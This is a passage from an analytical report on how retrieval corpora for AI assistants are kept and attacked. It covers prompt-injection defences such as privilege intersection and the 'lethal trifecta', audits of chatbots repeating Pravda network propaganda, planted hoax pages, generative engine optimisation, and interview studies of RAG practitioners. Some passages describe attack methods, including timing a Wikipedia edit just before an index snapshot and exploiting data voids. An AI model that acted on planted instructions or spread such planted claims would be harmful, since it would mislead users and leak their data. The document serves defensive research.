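David C writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection for every possible input because of how the database works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about prompt injection. The low rates for Opus 5 came later, but they don't contradict this view, because a benchmark can show only that a model resisted the attacks tested.

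The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. In its notice announcing the guidance, it advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, restrict them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Training, detection and limits on what a system may do

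#### Training the model

Training has probably produced much of the recent improvement. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6 as a browser agent. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 80.41% for Opus 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview. With them, it was 7.43% and 0%. The safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.6 by about nine tenths, but it was still higher than the rate for Mythos Preview without safeguards. The models also differ in general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against injection.

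Developers can make the model's task easier by marking which text is data. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made injection harder. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text and telling the model never to execute commands in it. An operator can add these labels without retraining the model, but Reco's test shows that a model may still ignore such an instruction.

#### Detecting instructions

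A detector looks for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Like the filters for false documents, it has difficulty because hostile text can look ordinary. "Please send me the latest project figures" is a normal sentence in a business email. Blocking every message that contains a request would remove much of the mail an assistant is meant to search, while blocking known phrases would stop only careless attackers. David C warns that attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

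Detection works better as one layer among several. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny on combining a well-trained model, probes that look for injections and a setting called Auto Mode in the company's coding tool. Cherny puts the success rate of injections against this combination at "~0". The figure applies to that tool, and an assistant with different safeguards could do worse.

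Logs help with attacks that get past the detector. David C recommends recording enough of the model's input, output and use of tools to recognise suspicious activity. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, so failed actions can give an early warning. With EchoLeak, a log of the retrieved passages would have included the email even if the answer did not cite it.

#### Limiting what the system may do

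The third approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and uses ordinary software to limit the damage. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges drop to those of that party. For a user *u* and passages from sources *s*₁ to *sₖ*, the rule becomes:

allowed actions = *A*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*sₖ*)

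*A* is the set of actions that a person or source may take, and ∩ keeps only the actions common to all the sets. Suppose an employee may search the finance folder and send email from a company account, but an outside sender may do neither. Once the assistant has read the outsider's message, it is no longer allowed to do either, however persuasive the message is.

In a RAG system, this rule has to apply before the passages reach the model. A retriever may return an outside email and a confidential finance report together, and revoking the assistant's access to the finance folder afterwards does not remove the report from the model's input. The operator has to either keep outside and confidential text in separate model calls or block every route by which data could leave, including links and images in the answer.

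In his account of EchoLeak, Willison explains why either measure helps. He uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. An assistant that reads only public pages has no private data to leak, and one that searches only approved internal policies is exposed to little malicious text.

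Removing one of the three usually makes the assistant less useful. Staff may want it to compare a customer's email with an internal price list, which a strict separation would prevent. Reddy and Gujral write that after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information.

These limits are the most dependable protection against theft and unauthorised actions, because they work even when the model follows the attacker's text. They do much less to keep answers accurate. In the travel-expenses example, the assistant can recommend the sender's agency without any special privileges, since giving advice about hotels is its job. Preventing that requires either keeping the email out of the corpus or using a model that reads the recommendation without adopting it.

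## Audits of AI systems that use the open web as their corpus

The operator of a chatbot that searches the web cannot decide what people publish there, and nobody is in charge of the web as a whole. An employer, by contrast, can stop its assistant from indexing outside email.

When a chatbot uses the open web as its corpus, a search engine selects the pages. In the notation used earlier, *D* is every page the engine has indexed and *R* is its ranking, which the chatbot's operator may not control. Web rankings use other signals besides text similarity, such as links from other sites, but publishers can work to raise their own pages, a practice called search engine optimisation. Auditors cannot inspect such a corpus, so they ask chatbots about known false claims and count how often the answers repeat them.

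### Two audits of the Pravda network

Several audits concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages, and produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them; one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing for AI systems.

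NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They repeated every question four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern.

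| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Style of question | neutral, leading and malicious | neutral |
| What counted as repeating a claim | stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much less on how often chatbots linked to Pravda pages than on how often they repeated Pravda's claims. Excluding the two chatbots in NewsGuard's test that never cite sources raises its share of answers with links only to 16%. The dispute is therefore more about how chatbots used Pravda pages than whether they found them.

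The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although Ukraine had never banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, which made it easy to answer "no". NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three styles of question, so readers can't tell from its total how often chatbots answered neutral questions wrongly.

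Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard withheld its full list of questions and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second objection is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rules counted an answer as a refutation if it called the claim misinformation and as a failure if it repeated the claim with only a word of caution.

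The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Adding one question that every chatbot always got wrong would have raised the failure rate from 5% to 12%.

Individual chatbots also failed in different ways. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, or 27% of its own answers. Google's Gemini never linked to the network, yet it confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Removing Pravda sites from the search results would not obviously have helped Gemini. Blocking the network is also difficult. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 and instead used the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. The links that Alyukov and colleagues found on 22 April suggest that Copilot had not completely stopped using the sites.

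### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If someone asks about an event that never happened, the only pages describing it may be those that invented it. The search engine returns them because it has nothing better, and the model may then treat them as evidence. Their results by type of question fit this account:

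| Type of question | Answers | Linked to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had infiltrated chatbots broadly, its pages would have turned up for the well-known claims too. But the questions about obscure details differed in two ways. They had less reliable coverage, and they also closely matched the names and figures in the Pravda stories, which would help a search engine find those stories even if better pages existed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test other explanations, including that the models made up some of the answers.

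Gaps in reliable information can also help deliberate infiltration succeed. A commentary on Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the two audits do not contradict each other, since propaganda does best where such information is scarce. A network that republishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them.

Some gaps exist because publishers keep AI systems out. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points to leading newspapers that charge for access or block AI companies' web crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar is free.

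A fact-check can fill a gap in the web's coverage of a false claim. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes an informal retest of some of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot this time rejected the Truth Social claim and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's publicity may have supplied some of the missing coverage. If so, repeating an audit's questions after publication makes chatbots look better than they would on new claims.

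### Larger and narrower audits in 2026

The largest audit so far supports the lower figures. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for questions from ordinary news. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

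In July 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots correctly refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. Some of the remaining answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, repeated an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

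NPR also checked ordinary search engines, which most auditors had not done. It counted a results page as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. The comparison is rough because a list of links can't be scored in the same way as a written answer, but it shows that some of the risk comes from the web itself and predates chatbots.

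Results were far worse in a test that targeted gaps in media coverage. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media did not cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that named the Russian source or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third.

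One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact. An auditor who asks a chatbot each question only once could record any one of these answers.

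GDI also tested Claude with and without an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included those sites; with it, one did. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect. Other sites may carry the same claim, and removing a bad page does not add a reliable one in its place.

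#### Why the rates differ so much

A chatbot can have a failure rate of 70% in one audit and under 10% in another without having changed. Its overall rate *r* is an average over kinds of question:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₁ is the failure rate for the first kind of question and *w*₁ is the share of questions of that kind. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in answer to 70% of questions that fall into a gap and 2% of all others. If one question in a hundred falls into a gap, the overall failure rate is 2.7%. If an auditor writes a test in which half the questions fall into a gap, the overall rate is 36%.

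An auditor chooses how to weight the questions, but only the companies know what users ask. Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregated data on this. Google objected to NPR's test on similar grounds, calling the questions rare and unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to treat NPR's result as a general error rate, but users who ask those rare questions can still get wrong answers.

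Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated 18% of false claims in the news in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. The news changed between tests, and the January 2026 test included an eleventh chatbot, so the figures reflect changes in both the claims and the models.

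An auditor also cannot learn from an answer why someone published the page behind it, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. NewsGuard cites the French agency Viginum, which found that the Pravda network deliberately optimises its pages for search engines. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* refers to leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to influence the sources that AI systems use. These documents are much better evidence of a plan than any chatbot's answer, but they do not show that the plan worked.

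### Pages planted as a test

Some journalists have planted a false page themselves, so the source of the claim is known. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for this second list during their conversation, Google's AI Overview described the fictional officers.

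The subject was easy to dominate because it was new. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject, so Germain's page had no established competitor. His title also closely matched the question he expected people to ask. In laboratory attacks, the same two advantages let a few planted passages succeed among millions.

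A second attempt on the same subject failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now mentioned his victory, including a BBC article that called it untrue. If he is right, debunking a claim does not always help, because a system may count the debunking as one more page about the claim. But he is guessing from a single case, and nobody tested the idea by varying the number of pages. Reporters also have more reason to write about a hoax that works than one that doesn't, so these stories don't show how often such hoaxes succeed.

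### Pages written to influence AI answers

Companies have a commercial reason to do what Germain did as a joke. He mentions a study of requests to ChatGPT for the best product or service in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a page on which a company ranked itself first among its competitors. Such a page may contain no false facts, and a citation doesn't prove that ChatGPT adopted the ranking. But the company chose the criteria, and a user who reads only the chatbot's answer may not notice who wrote the list.

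The trade in such pages is called generative engine optimisation. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies in the trade and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025, projected to exceed $17 billion by 2034. He also co-wrote *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report from the British think tank Demos on political uses of the same techniques.

Demos researchers collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the European Union. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without naming their source. The last group fails condition 1, identity, because readers can't look up or judge a source that the answer doesn't name.

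### Wikipedia's edit history

Wikipedia is almost as open to new text as the rest of the web, but it keeps far better records. Each article's history normally lists every saved version, with its time and the account that saved it. Readers can compare versions, and editors can restore earlier ones. Wikipedia therefore provides a change log (condition 2) and much of the means of recovery (condition 4), although account names are often pseudonyms and no office is responsible for an article. It mostly lacks controlled writing (condition 3) and relies on people noticing bad edits afterwards.

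This works less well for an operator that copies Wikipedia into its own index, because the copy does not change when an editor reverses a false edit. Suppose the edit lasts *L* hours and the operator makes a new copy every *T* hours. If *L* is shorter than *T* and the timing is random:

P(the copy contains the edit) = *L* / *T*

With monthly copies, an edit that lasts six hours has a chance of 6 in 720, or about 0.8%, of entering the index. If it does, it stays for the whole month. The expected exposure is (*L* / *T*) × *T* = *L*, where *L* is how long the edit lasts and *T* is the time between copies. That is still six hours, so copying does not make random vandalism worse on average. But an attacker who knows the date of the next copy can edit just before it, and the six-hour edit will then stay in the index for 720 hours.

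A chatbot that fetches the live article picks up the reversal as soon as an editor makes it, but it can also pick up a false edit made a minute earlier. An operator could instead copy only versions that have stood unchanged for several days, which would keep out edits that others quickly reverse but would also delay corrections.

Wikipedia's edit history does not protect against a false statement that editors accept. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. Material from sanctioned outlets such as RT could reach Wikipedia this way under another name. If software then cuts the article into passages and drops the footnotes, the model receives the claim as Wikipedia's own. An editor who recognises a Pravda address can still remove the citation and use the history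 to find which account added it and what else that account has written.

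## Interviews and case studies on how organisations keep their knowledge bases

An organisation can appoint an owner for every document in its own corpus, which nobody can do for the open web. It can also mark old versions, log changes and decide who may add text. Long before AI assistants existed, archivists were studying whether organisations do these things.

### Record systems around 2000

MacNeil reports that offices in the InterPARES case studies relied mainly on general controls over whole systems and gave little separate attention to the authenticity of individual records. They most often protected the integrity of records with passwords and other access privileges, followed by rules against changing finished records, audit trails and backups. To establish a record's identity, they used classification codes, links between related records and short descriptive profiles, but these varied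 greatly between systems.

Many offices seemed confident that their general controls were enough to ensure authenticity. MacNeil thinks this confidence was clearly misplaced in many cases, because the interviewers found so few controls. She acknowledges that the staff may have understood "authenticity" differently from archivists.

General controls such as passwords can stop a stranger from altering the 2023 travel policy, but they don't show whether the policy has lapsed. MacNeil also notes that developers were still designing systems to manage data, even where the work seemed to require fixed records. If staff overwrite the hotel limit in a database field, the system holds the latest figure but may keep no trace of last year's limit.

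### Interviews with people who build RAG systems

Two recent interview studies cover retrieval corpora directly. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners between early April and early June 2025. Six worked for companies with more than 250 employees and seven for smaller ones. Twelve rated their systems below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 7 means roughly a prototype working in its real environment. The interviews are therefore mostly about pilots and provide little evidence of how companies maintain a corpus over several years.

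The interviewees scored twelve requirements out of 10 for importance. Data protection averaged 8.9, answer quality 8.7 and security 8.5, while ethics and bias averaged 5.6. These scores reflect practitioners' priorities, not how well their systems perform. Six interviewees said that quality had to include the quality of the underlying documents, so the researchers widened their definition of quality.

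Preparing the documents was one of the interviewees' main difficulties. Four described material scattered across different systems and formats. Two had trouble telling whether two entries referred to the same person or thing, or to different ones with similar names. One of these two also found that the same abbreviation meant different things in different documents. That interviewee replaced the vector index with a knowledge graph, which stores named things and the relations between them.

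Eight interviewees relied on people to judge the system's answers, and only two described automated evaluation. Most of the human testers judged from their own experience. This works if the tester knows the current rule, but someone who remembers the old hotel limit could mark an outdated answer as correct. Two companies used a fixed set of test questions, which makes it easier to compare versions of a system but would miss a planted document aimed at any other question.

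### Old versions and missing owners

Bruinsma's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Beyond Technical Optimisation*, looks more closely at how organisations maintain their documents. It draws on 14 interviews from October to December 2025 about assistants for employees in large organisations active in the Netherlands. Data quality or ownership came up in 12 of the interviews.

One consultant described a client's shared folders, which had no consistent structure and held several versions of the same document. Another described companies with "100 different versions of documents scattered around" and no idea which was the latest. Developers can clean up a small collection by hand for a demonstration, which hides the problem. A third consultant recalled a system that worked well on a small, curated collection but got worse when the project moved to full use.

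Four of the 14 interviewees said that their software automatically checked for changed files. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Some of the others may also have used such checks without mentioning them.

Automatic checks deal with only part of the delay between a change in the rules and a correct answer:

total delay = time until someone corrects the document + time until the index contains the correction

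Suppose the finance department raises the hotel limit on 1 March, someone adds the new limit to the policy document on 1 June, and the index updates a day later. The assistant gives the old limit for 93 days, and faster indexing could remove only one of those days. An AI developer in the study likewise called freshness a data maintenance problem, not an AI problem.

The most detailed account of ownership comes from the consultant whose system got worse. On one project, staff had begun to treat another source as correct while nobody updated the master document. When the consultants asked a department to fix such problems, they often heard that the person responsible had left the company. He recommended central standards, with each department responsible for its own documents.

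His example shows a weakness in condition 5, which requires one authoritative version. An operator who labelled the master document as authoritative and filtered out everything else would have removed the better source. The label is useful only while someone maintains the document.

Nine of the 14 interviewees worked for the same consulting firm, and Bruinsma classified all the answers alone. Consultants also have a reason to blame a client's documents for disappointing results, and the consultant quoted on ownership said that clients blame his team when it is late to report bad data. The general complaint about poor documents is more credible than any one story, because Brehme and colleagues also heard it from a separate group. The account of why nobody takes ownership depends largely on one man's experience.

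### Permission to read and permission to write

Interviewees in both studies found access rules difficult. A product owner at a research institution called them the biggest challenge still to solve. A team at a financial institution thought that separate databases would work for two or three departments but not for ten. One consultant explained that software can filter documents by the logged-in employee's permissions, but only the client can decide who should see what, and many clients do not know.

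These rules control who may read a document, which protects confidentiality, a matter the nine trust conditions do not cover. Condition 3 concerns who may write, and the interviews contain much less about that. One developer's team considers proposals to add whole collections, asking mainly whether the material will stay current and interest the entire organisation. An engineer at a semiconductor company gives colleagues guidelines for files they want to add, such as using Word instead of PDF and dividing the text with headings. Neither interviewee described checking whether the contributor has authority over the subject.

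Mistakes in read permissions can go unnoticed for years. In *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder*, the European Data Protection Board describes a university that kept personal data in Microsoft Teams folders open to employees who had no need to see it. The problem began when the university adopted Teams in August 2018, and an employee discovered it in February 2024. An AI assistant searching with each employee's permissions could have brought up those documents in reply to an ordinary question. One case is not enough to tell how common such folders are.

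#### Whether interviewees mentioned planted documents

Brehme and colleagues list two safety concerns that interviewees raised: jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and using conversations with the assistant to collect data about employees. They do not list planted documents. The last of these interviews took place in early June 2025, just before Microsoft disclosed the EchoLeak flaw.

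Bruinsma's interviews began about four months after that. The thesis's literature review mentions malicious prompt injection and tampering with the knowledge base, but neither appears among the 78 codes Bruinsma used to classify the interviewees' answers. The interview guide had questions about access control, governance and compliance but none about attacks, so some interviewees may have had defences they didn't describe. Still, when asked open questions about their biggest challenges, interviewees talked about stale files and permissions.

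A privacy choice could make an attack harder to investigate. The developer who spoke of data maintenance saves each conversation on the employee's own laptop because the organisation did not want a central store. Unless the system separately logs the passages it fetched, investigators would need that laptop to trace a wrong answer.

### Dated snapshots at LinkedIn

A company that treats its corpus as part of a live product can do much more. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the site's members and customers. Its corpus combines help articles, learning material and product documentation. Software labels each document with its product, its language or region, and the date of the snapshot (a copy of the whole collection) it belongs to.

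Each refresh creates a new snapshot, and a pointer directs the search to the latest one:

*R*(*q*, *D*ₘ), where *D*ₘ is the most recent snapshot

LinkedIn keeps the older snapshots in storage but leaves them out of the search, so it can retire an article and still have a record of what its assistant could have read on an earlier date. The search also returns each document's web address and source, so that the system can cite the document and staff can audit it.

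A snapshot date records when the software copied an article, which may be long after someone wrote it. If both travel policies were still in the folder at the next refresh, both would get the same new date. The method removes outdated material only after someone withdraws it at the source, so it depends on the ownership that Bruinsma's interviewees found lacking.

When an index became polluted, LinkedIn's engineers could also redirect searches to a pool of content they knew to be safe. This cut recovery time from the hours a rebuild would have taken to minutes. Wang and colleagues do not explain what polluted the index, but the same measure would help after an attack or an honest mistake, as long as the safe pool was unaffected.

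In a two-week experiment, the new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical conversations without human help, compared with 33.7% for the old one. LinkedIn had changed the instructions, the retrieval and the evaluation together, so the gain can't be credited to the snapshots. In a separate test, fewer than 0.1% of the assistant's answers contained a claim missing from the retrieved articles, but an answer that repeated an outdated article would have passed. These results are LinkedIn's own account of one deployment, and few organisations have a comparable engineering team.

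### Surveys and audits of government agencies

The National Archives of Australia's *Check-up 2025 Whole-of-Government Summary Report* (2026) is broader in scope, reporting how 175 public agencies rated their own practice in late 2025. The ratings cover the agencies' information in general, not the corpora behind their assistants.

| Practice | Agencies that usually or always follow it |
|---|---|
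| store information securely | 95% |
| create complete, accurate and sufficiently detailed information | 78% |
| ensure that systems meet minimum metadata requirements | 62% |
| promptly destroy material that has passed its retention period | 34% |
| check the consistency of metadata | 32% |

In this survey, "usually" can mean as little as 61% of the time, so an agency could be counted in the 95% and still store much of its material badly. On a five-point scale, agencies averaged 4.13 for storing and preserving information and 3.42 for describing it. A quarter of a century earlier, InterPARES had also found that offices took more care to protect records than to identify them.

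The survey also found that 86% of agencies had an information management policy, but 40% of all agencies had one that needed a review or an update. The figure for privacy policies was 23%. An assistant that indexed those documents would be unable to identify the outdated parts unless someone had marked them.

Old material also accumulates because destroying it takes work, and about half of the agencies named a lack of resources as an obstacle. A retrieval corpus may need to keep some of this material for late claims, but an agency that has not decided what to keep has probably not marked which documents are superseded. The survey's headline results include no figures for duplicate documents or for files that too many staff can open.

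Organisations do not yet use AI for much of this work. According to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*, 87% of the agencies use AI, but only 15% use it to manage information and 8% to create metadata. Their digital holdings rose from 424,902 terabytes in 2024 to 1,028,246 in 2025. Changes in how agencies counted may explain some of the increase, but even much slower growth would be hard to keep up with by hand.

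#### Checking the self-reports

In 2023 the Australian National Audit Office examined how the National Archives ran this survey and how two agencies managed their information. It found that agencies' answers contained errors and had undergone little verification. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's answers were largely accurate, with three errors. Several of the Australian National Maritime Museum's answers about governance and risk were inaccurate.

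The auditors also found problems that a percentage would not show. The department had left key information documents in draft for years. Its staff still used shared drives, and nobody monitored whether the controls on them worked. The museum had no organisation-wide accountability for information, and its staff often kept records on shared drives.

The same museum ran its catalogue of historical objects well, with clear oversight, guidance and templates. It told the auditors that it had concentrated on safety and core functions, such as exhibitions and the collection, because its resources were limited. Since one organisation can keep some information carefully and neglect other information, an employer's reputation for good record-keeping is weak evidence about the particular folder its AI assistant searches.

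Two agencies are too few to correct the national figures. However, the National Archives now publishes how each agency compares with others, as the auditors recommended, and this gives agencies a reason to rate themselves generously. The national figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The National Archives has paused the survey for 2026–2027, according to its *Check-up survey* page. In *Governance doesn't stop*, the software company Castlepoint Systems offers agencies a free replacement. A company that sells information-management software gains when a survey finds problems its products can fix. It also chooses the questions, and its respondents may already have been looking for such a product. For the same reasons, vendors' figures on duplicate files and excessive access deserve strong scepticism, even when the problem is real.

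### Practice compared with the trust conditions

The table compares these findings with the nine conditions. "Not reported" means that the interviews and surveys give no useful evidence about a condition, though some organisations may well meet it.

| Condition | In practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Identity | partly met | LinkedIn labels every document; only a third of Australian agencies regularly check their metadata |
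| 2 Owner and history | partly met | audit trails are common in record systems; Bruinsma's interviewees describe documents without owners |
| 3 Controlled writing | partly met in record systems, not reported for most corpora | passwords are common; interviewees discuss mainly permission to read |
| 4 Recovery | commonly met for source files, rarely reported for the index | backups and secure storage are common; LinkedIn has a safe pool |
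| 5 One authoritative version | partly met | LinkedIn retires old content; Bruinsma's interviewees describe many competing versions |
| 6 Faithful reproduction | partly met | developers work on formats and cutting; nobody describes recording what a passage lacks |
| 7 Retained context | partly met | LinkedIn returns the source address; many InterPARES systems did not link related records |
| 8 Reliable and accurate authorship | not reported for corpora | 78% of agencies say they usually create accurate information; no interviewee describes a second person checking a text |
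| 9 No authority to instruct | not reported | neither interview study describes a rule for instructions in fetched text |

Organisations come closest to meeting the conditions for a trustworthy corpus that ordinary computer administration already covers, such as backups and passwords, which a company needs whether or not it has an AI assistant. Marking a policy as superseded, by contrast, takes a decision by someone who knows the subject and may gain nothing from making it.

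Work on condition 6 has a similar bias. The interviewees chose passage lengths and file formats to get better answers, and those choices also tend to preserve meaning. But a developer who tests only the answers has little reason to record that the software dropped a footnote or a strikethrough, and a later investigator would need that record.

Several practitioners favour systems with a narrow scope. Two of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees recommend a separate system for each department or project, and most of Bruinsma's prefer an assistant for a narrow subject to a single assistant for everything. They say this gives better answers and keeps the project manageable. A narrow corpus is also easier to assign to one owner, who can decide which version applies and who may change it. The drawback is that an employee whose question involves both travel and tax rules may need two assistants.

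### When light curation is enough

Meeting every condition for every document would take a lot of work, and some uses do not justify it. One of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees rated answer quality at 3 out of 10, while everyone else gave it at least 8. The interviewee's company used retrieval to find examples of contract layouts. The output was either right or wrong, and the company could discard a wrong one without affecting the rest of the process.

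The head of AI at a software company told Bruinsma, more broadly, that a system will always get some questions wrong, so developers should judge it on ten thousand questions and accept individual failures. This is reasonable if the failures are scattered and do little harm. But if the assistant gave everyone the wrong hotel limit, an average over ten thousand questions would barely change.

A rough rule is that checking a document is worthwhile if

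*c* < *n* × *p* × *h*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *n* the number of answers that will depend on the document before the next check, *p* the chance that the document is wrong without users noticing, and *h* the average harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a yearly check of the hotel policy costs €30 in staff time. If 400 answers depend on the policy, the chance of an unnoticed error is 5% and each wrong answer costs €30, the expected loss is €600, so the check is worth making. If an old checklist on planning office parties has the same chance of error but supports only ten answers a year, with €2 of harm from each wrong one, the expected loss is €1 and the owner can leave it alone.

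The contract example fits this rule because the company could recognise a bad result, which made *p* very small. An employee who asks about an unfamiliar policy usually cannot tell when the answer is bad.

The rule works for honest errors but not for attacks. An attacker who wants to mislead staff will pick a subject where *n* and *h* are large, but one who wants to plant an instruction can put it even in the party checklist. An operator can therefore save money by reviewing minor documents less often, but still has to control who may write to any part of the index and limit what the system may do in response to any text it retrieves.

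## Errors that remain when the corpus is well kept

Legal publishers maintain their collections far more carefully than most employers maintain their policy documents. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both employ legal editors. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that a later court has overruled. Their databases come close to meeting several of the trust conditions, including identity, authoritative version and competent authorship. If a trustworthy corpus were enough to prevent errors, AI tools that search these databases would rarely be wrong.

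### Legal research tools

Legal publishers advertised their AI research tools as avoiding hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such promises by putting 202 questions to three tools between March and May 2024. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general legal questions, 70 about law that varies by place or had changed over time, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise.

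The researchers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. They counted it as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
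| Lexis+ AI | cases, statutes, regulations, commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | cases, statutes, regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | guides by the publisher's own lawyers | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI had the most closely edited corpus, a set of guides produced by more than 650 lawyers. It often had no answer because the guides cover less than the law itself. But excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. One answer stated that courts still judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three guides it cited discussed the change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

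Westlaw's high rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If each statement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten statements has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 33% chance.

#### Objections and newer tests

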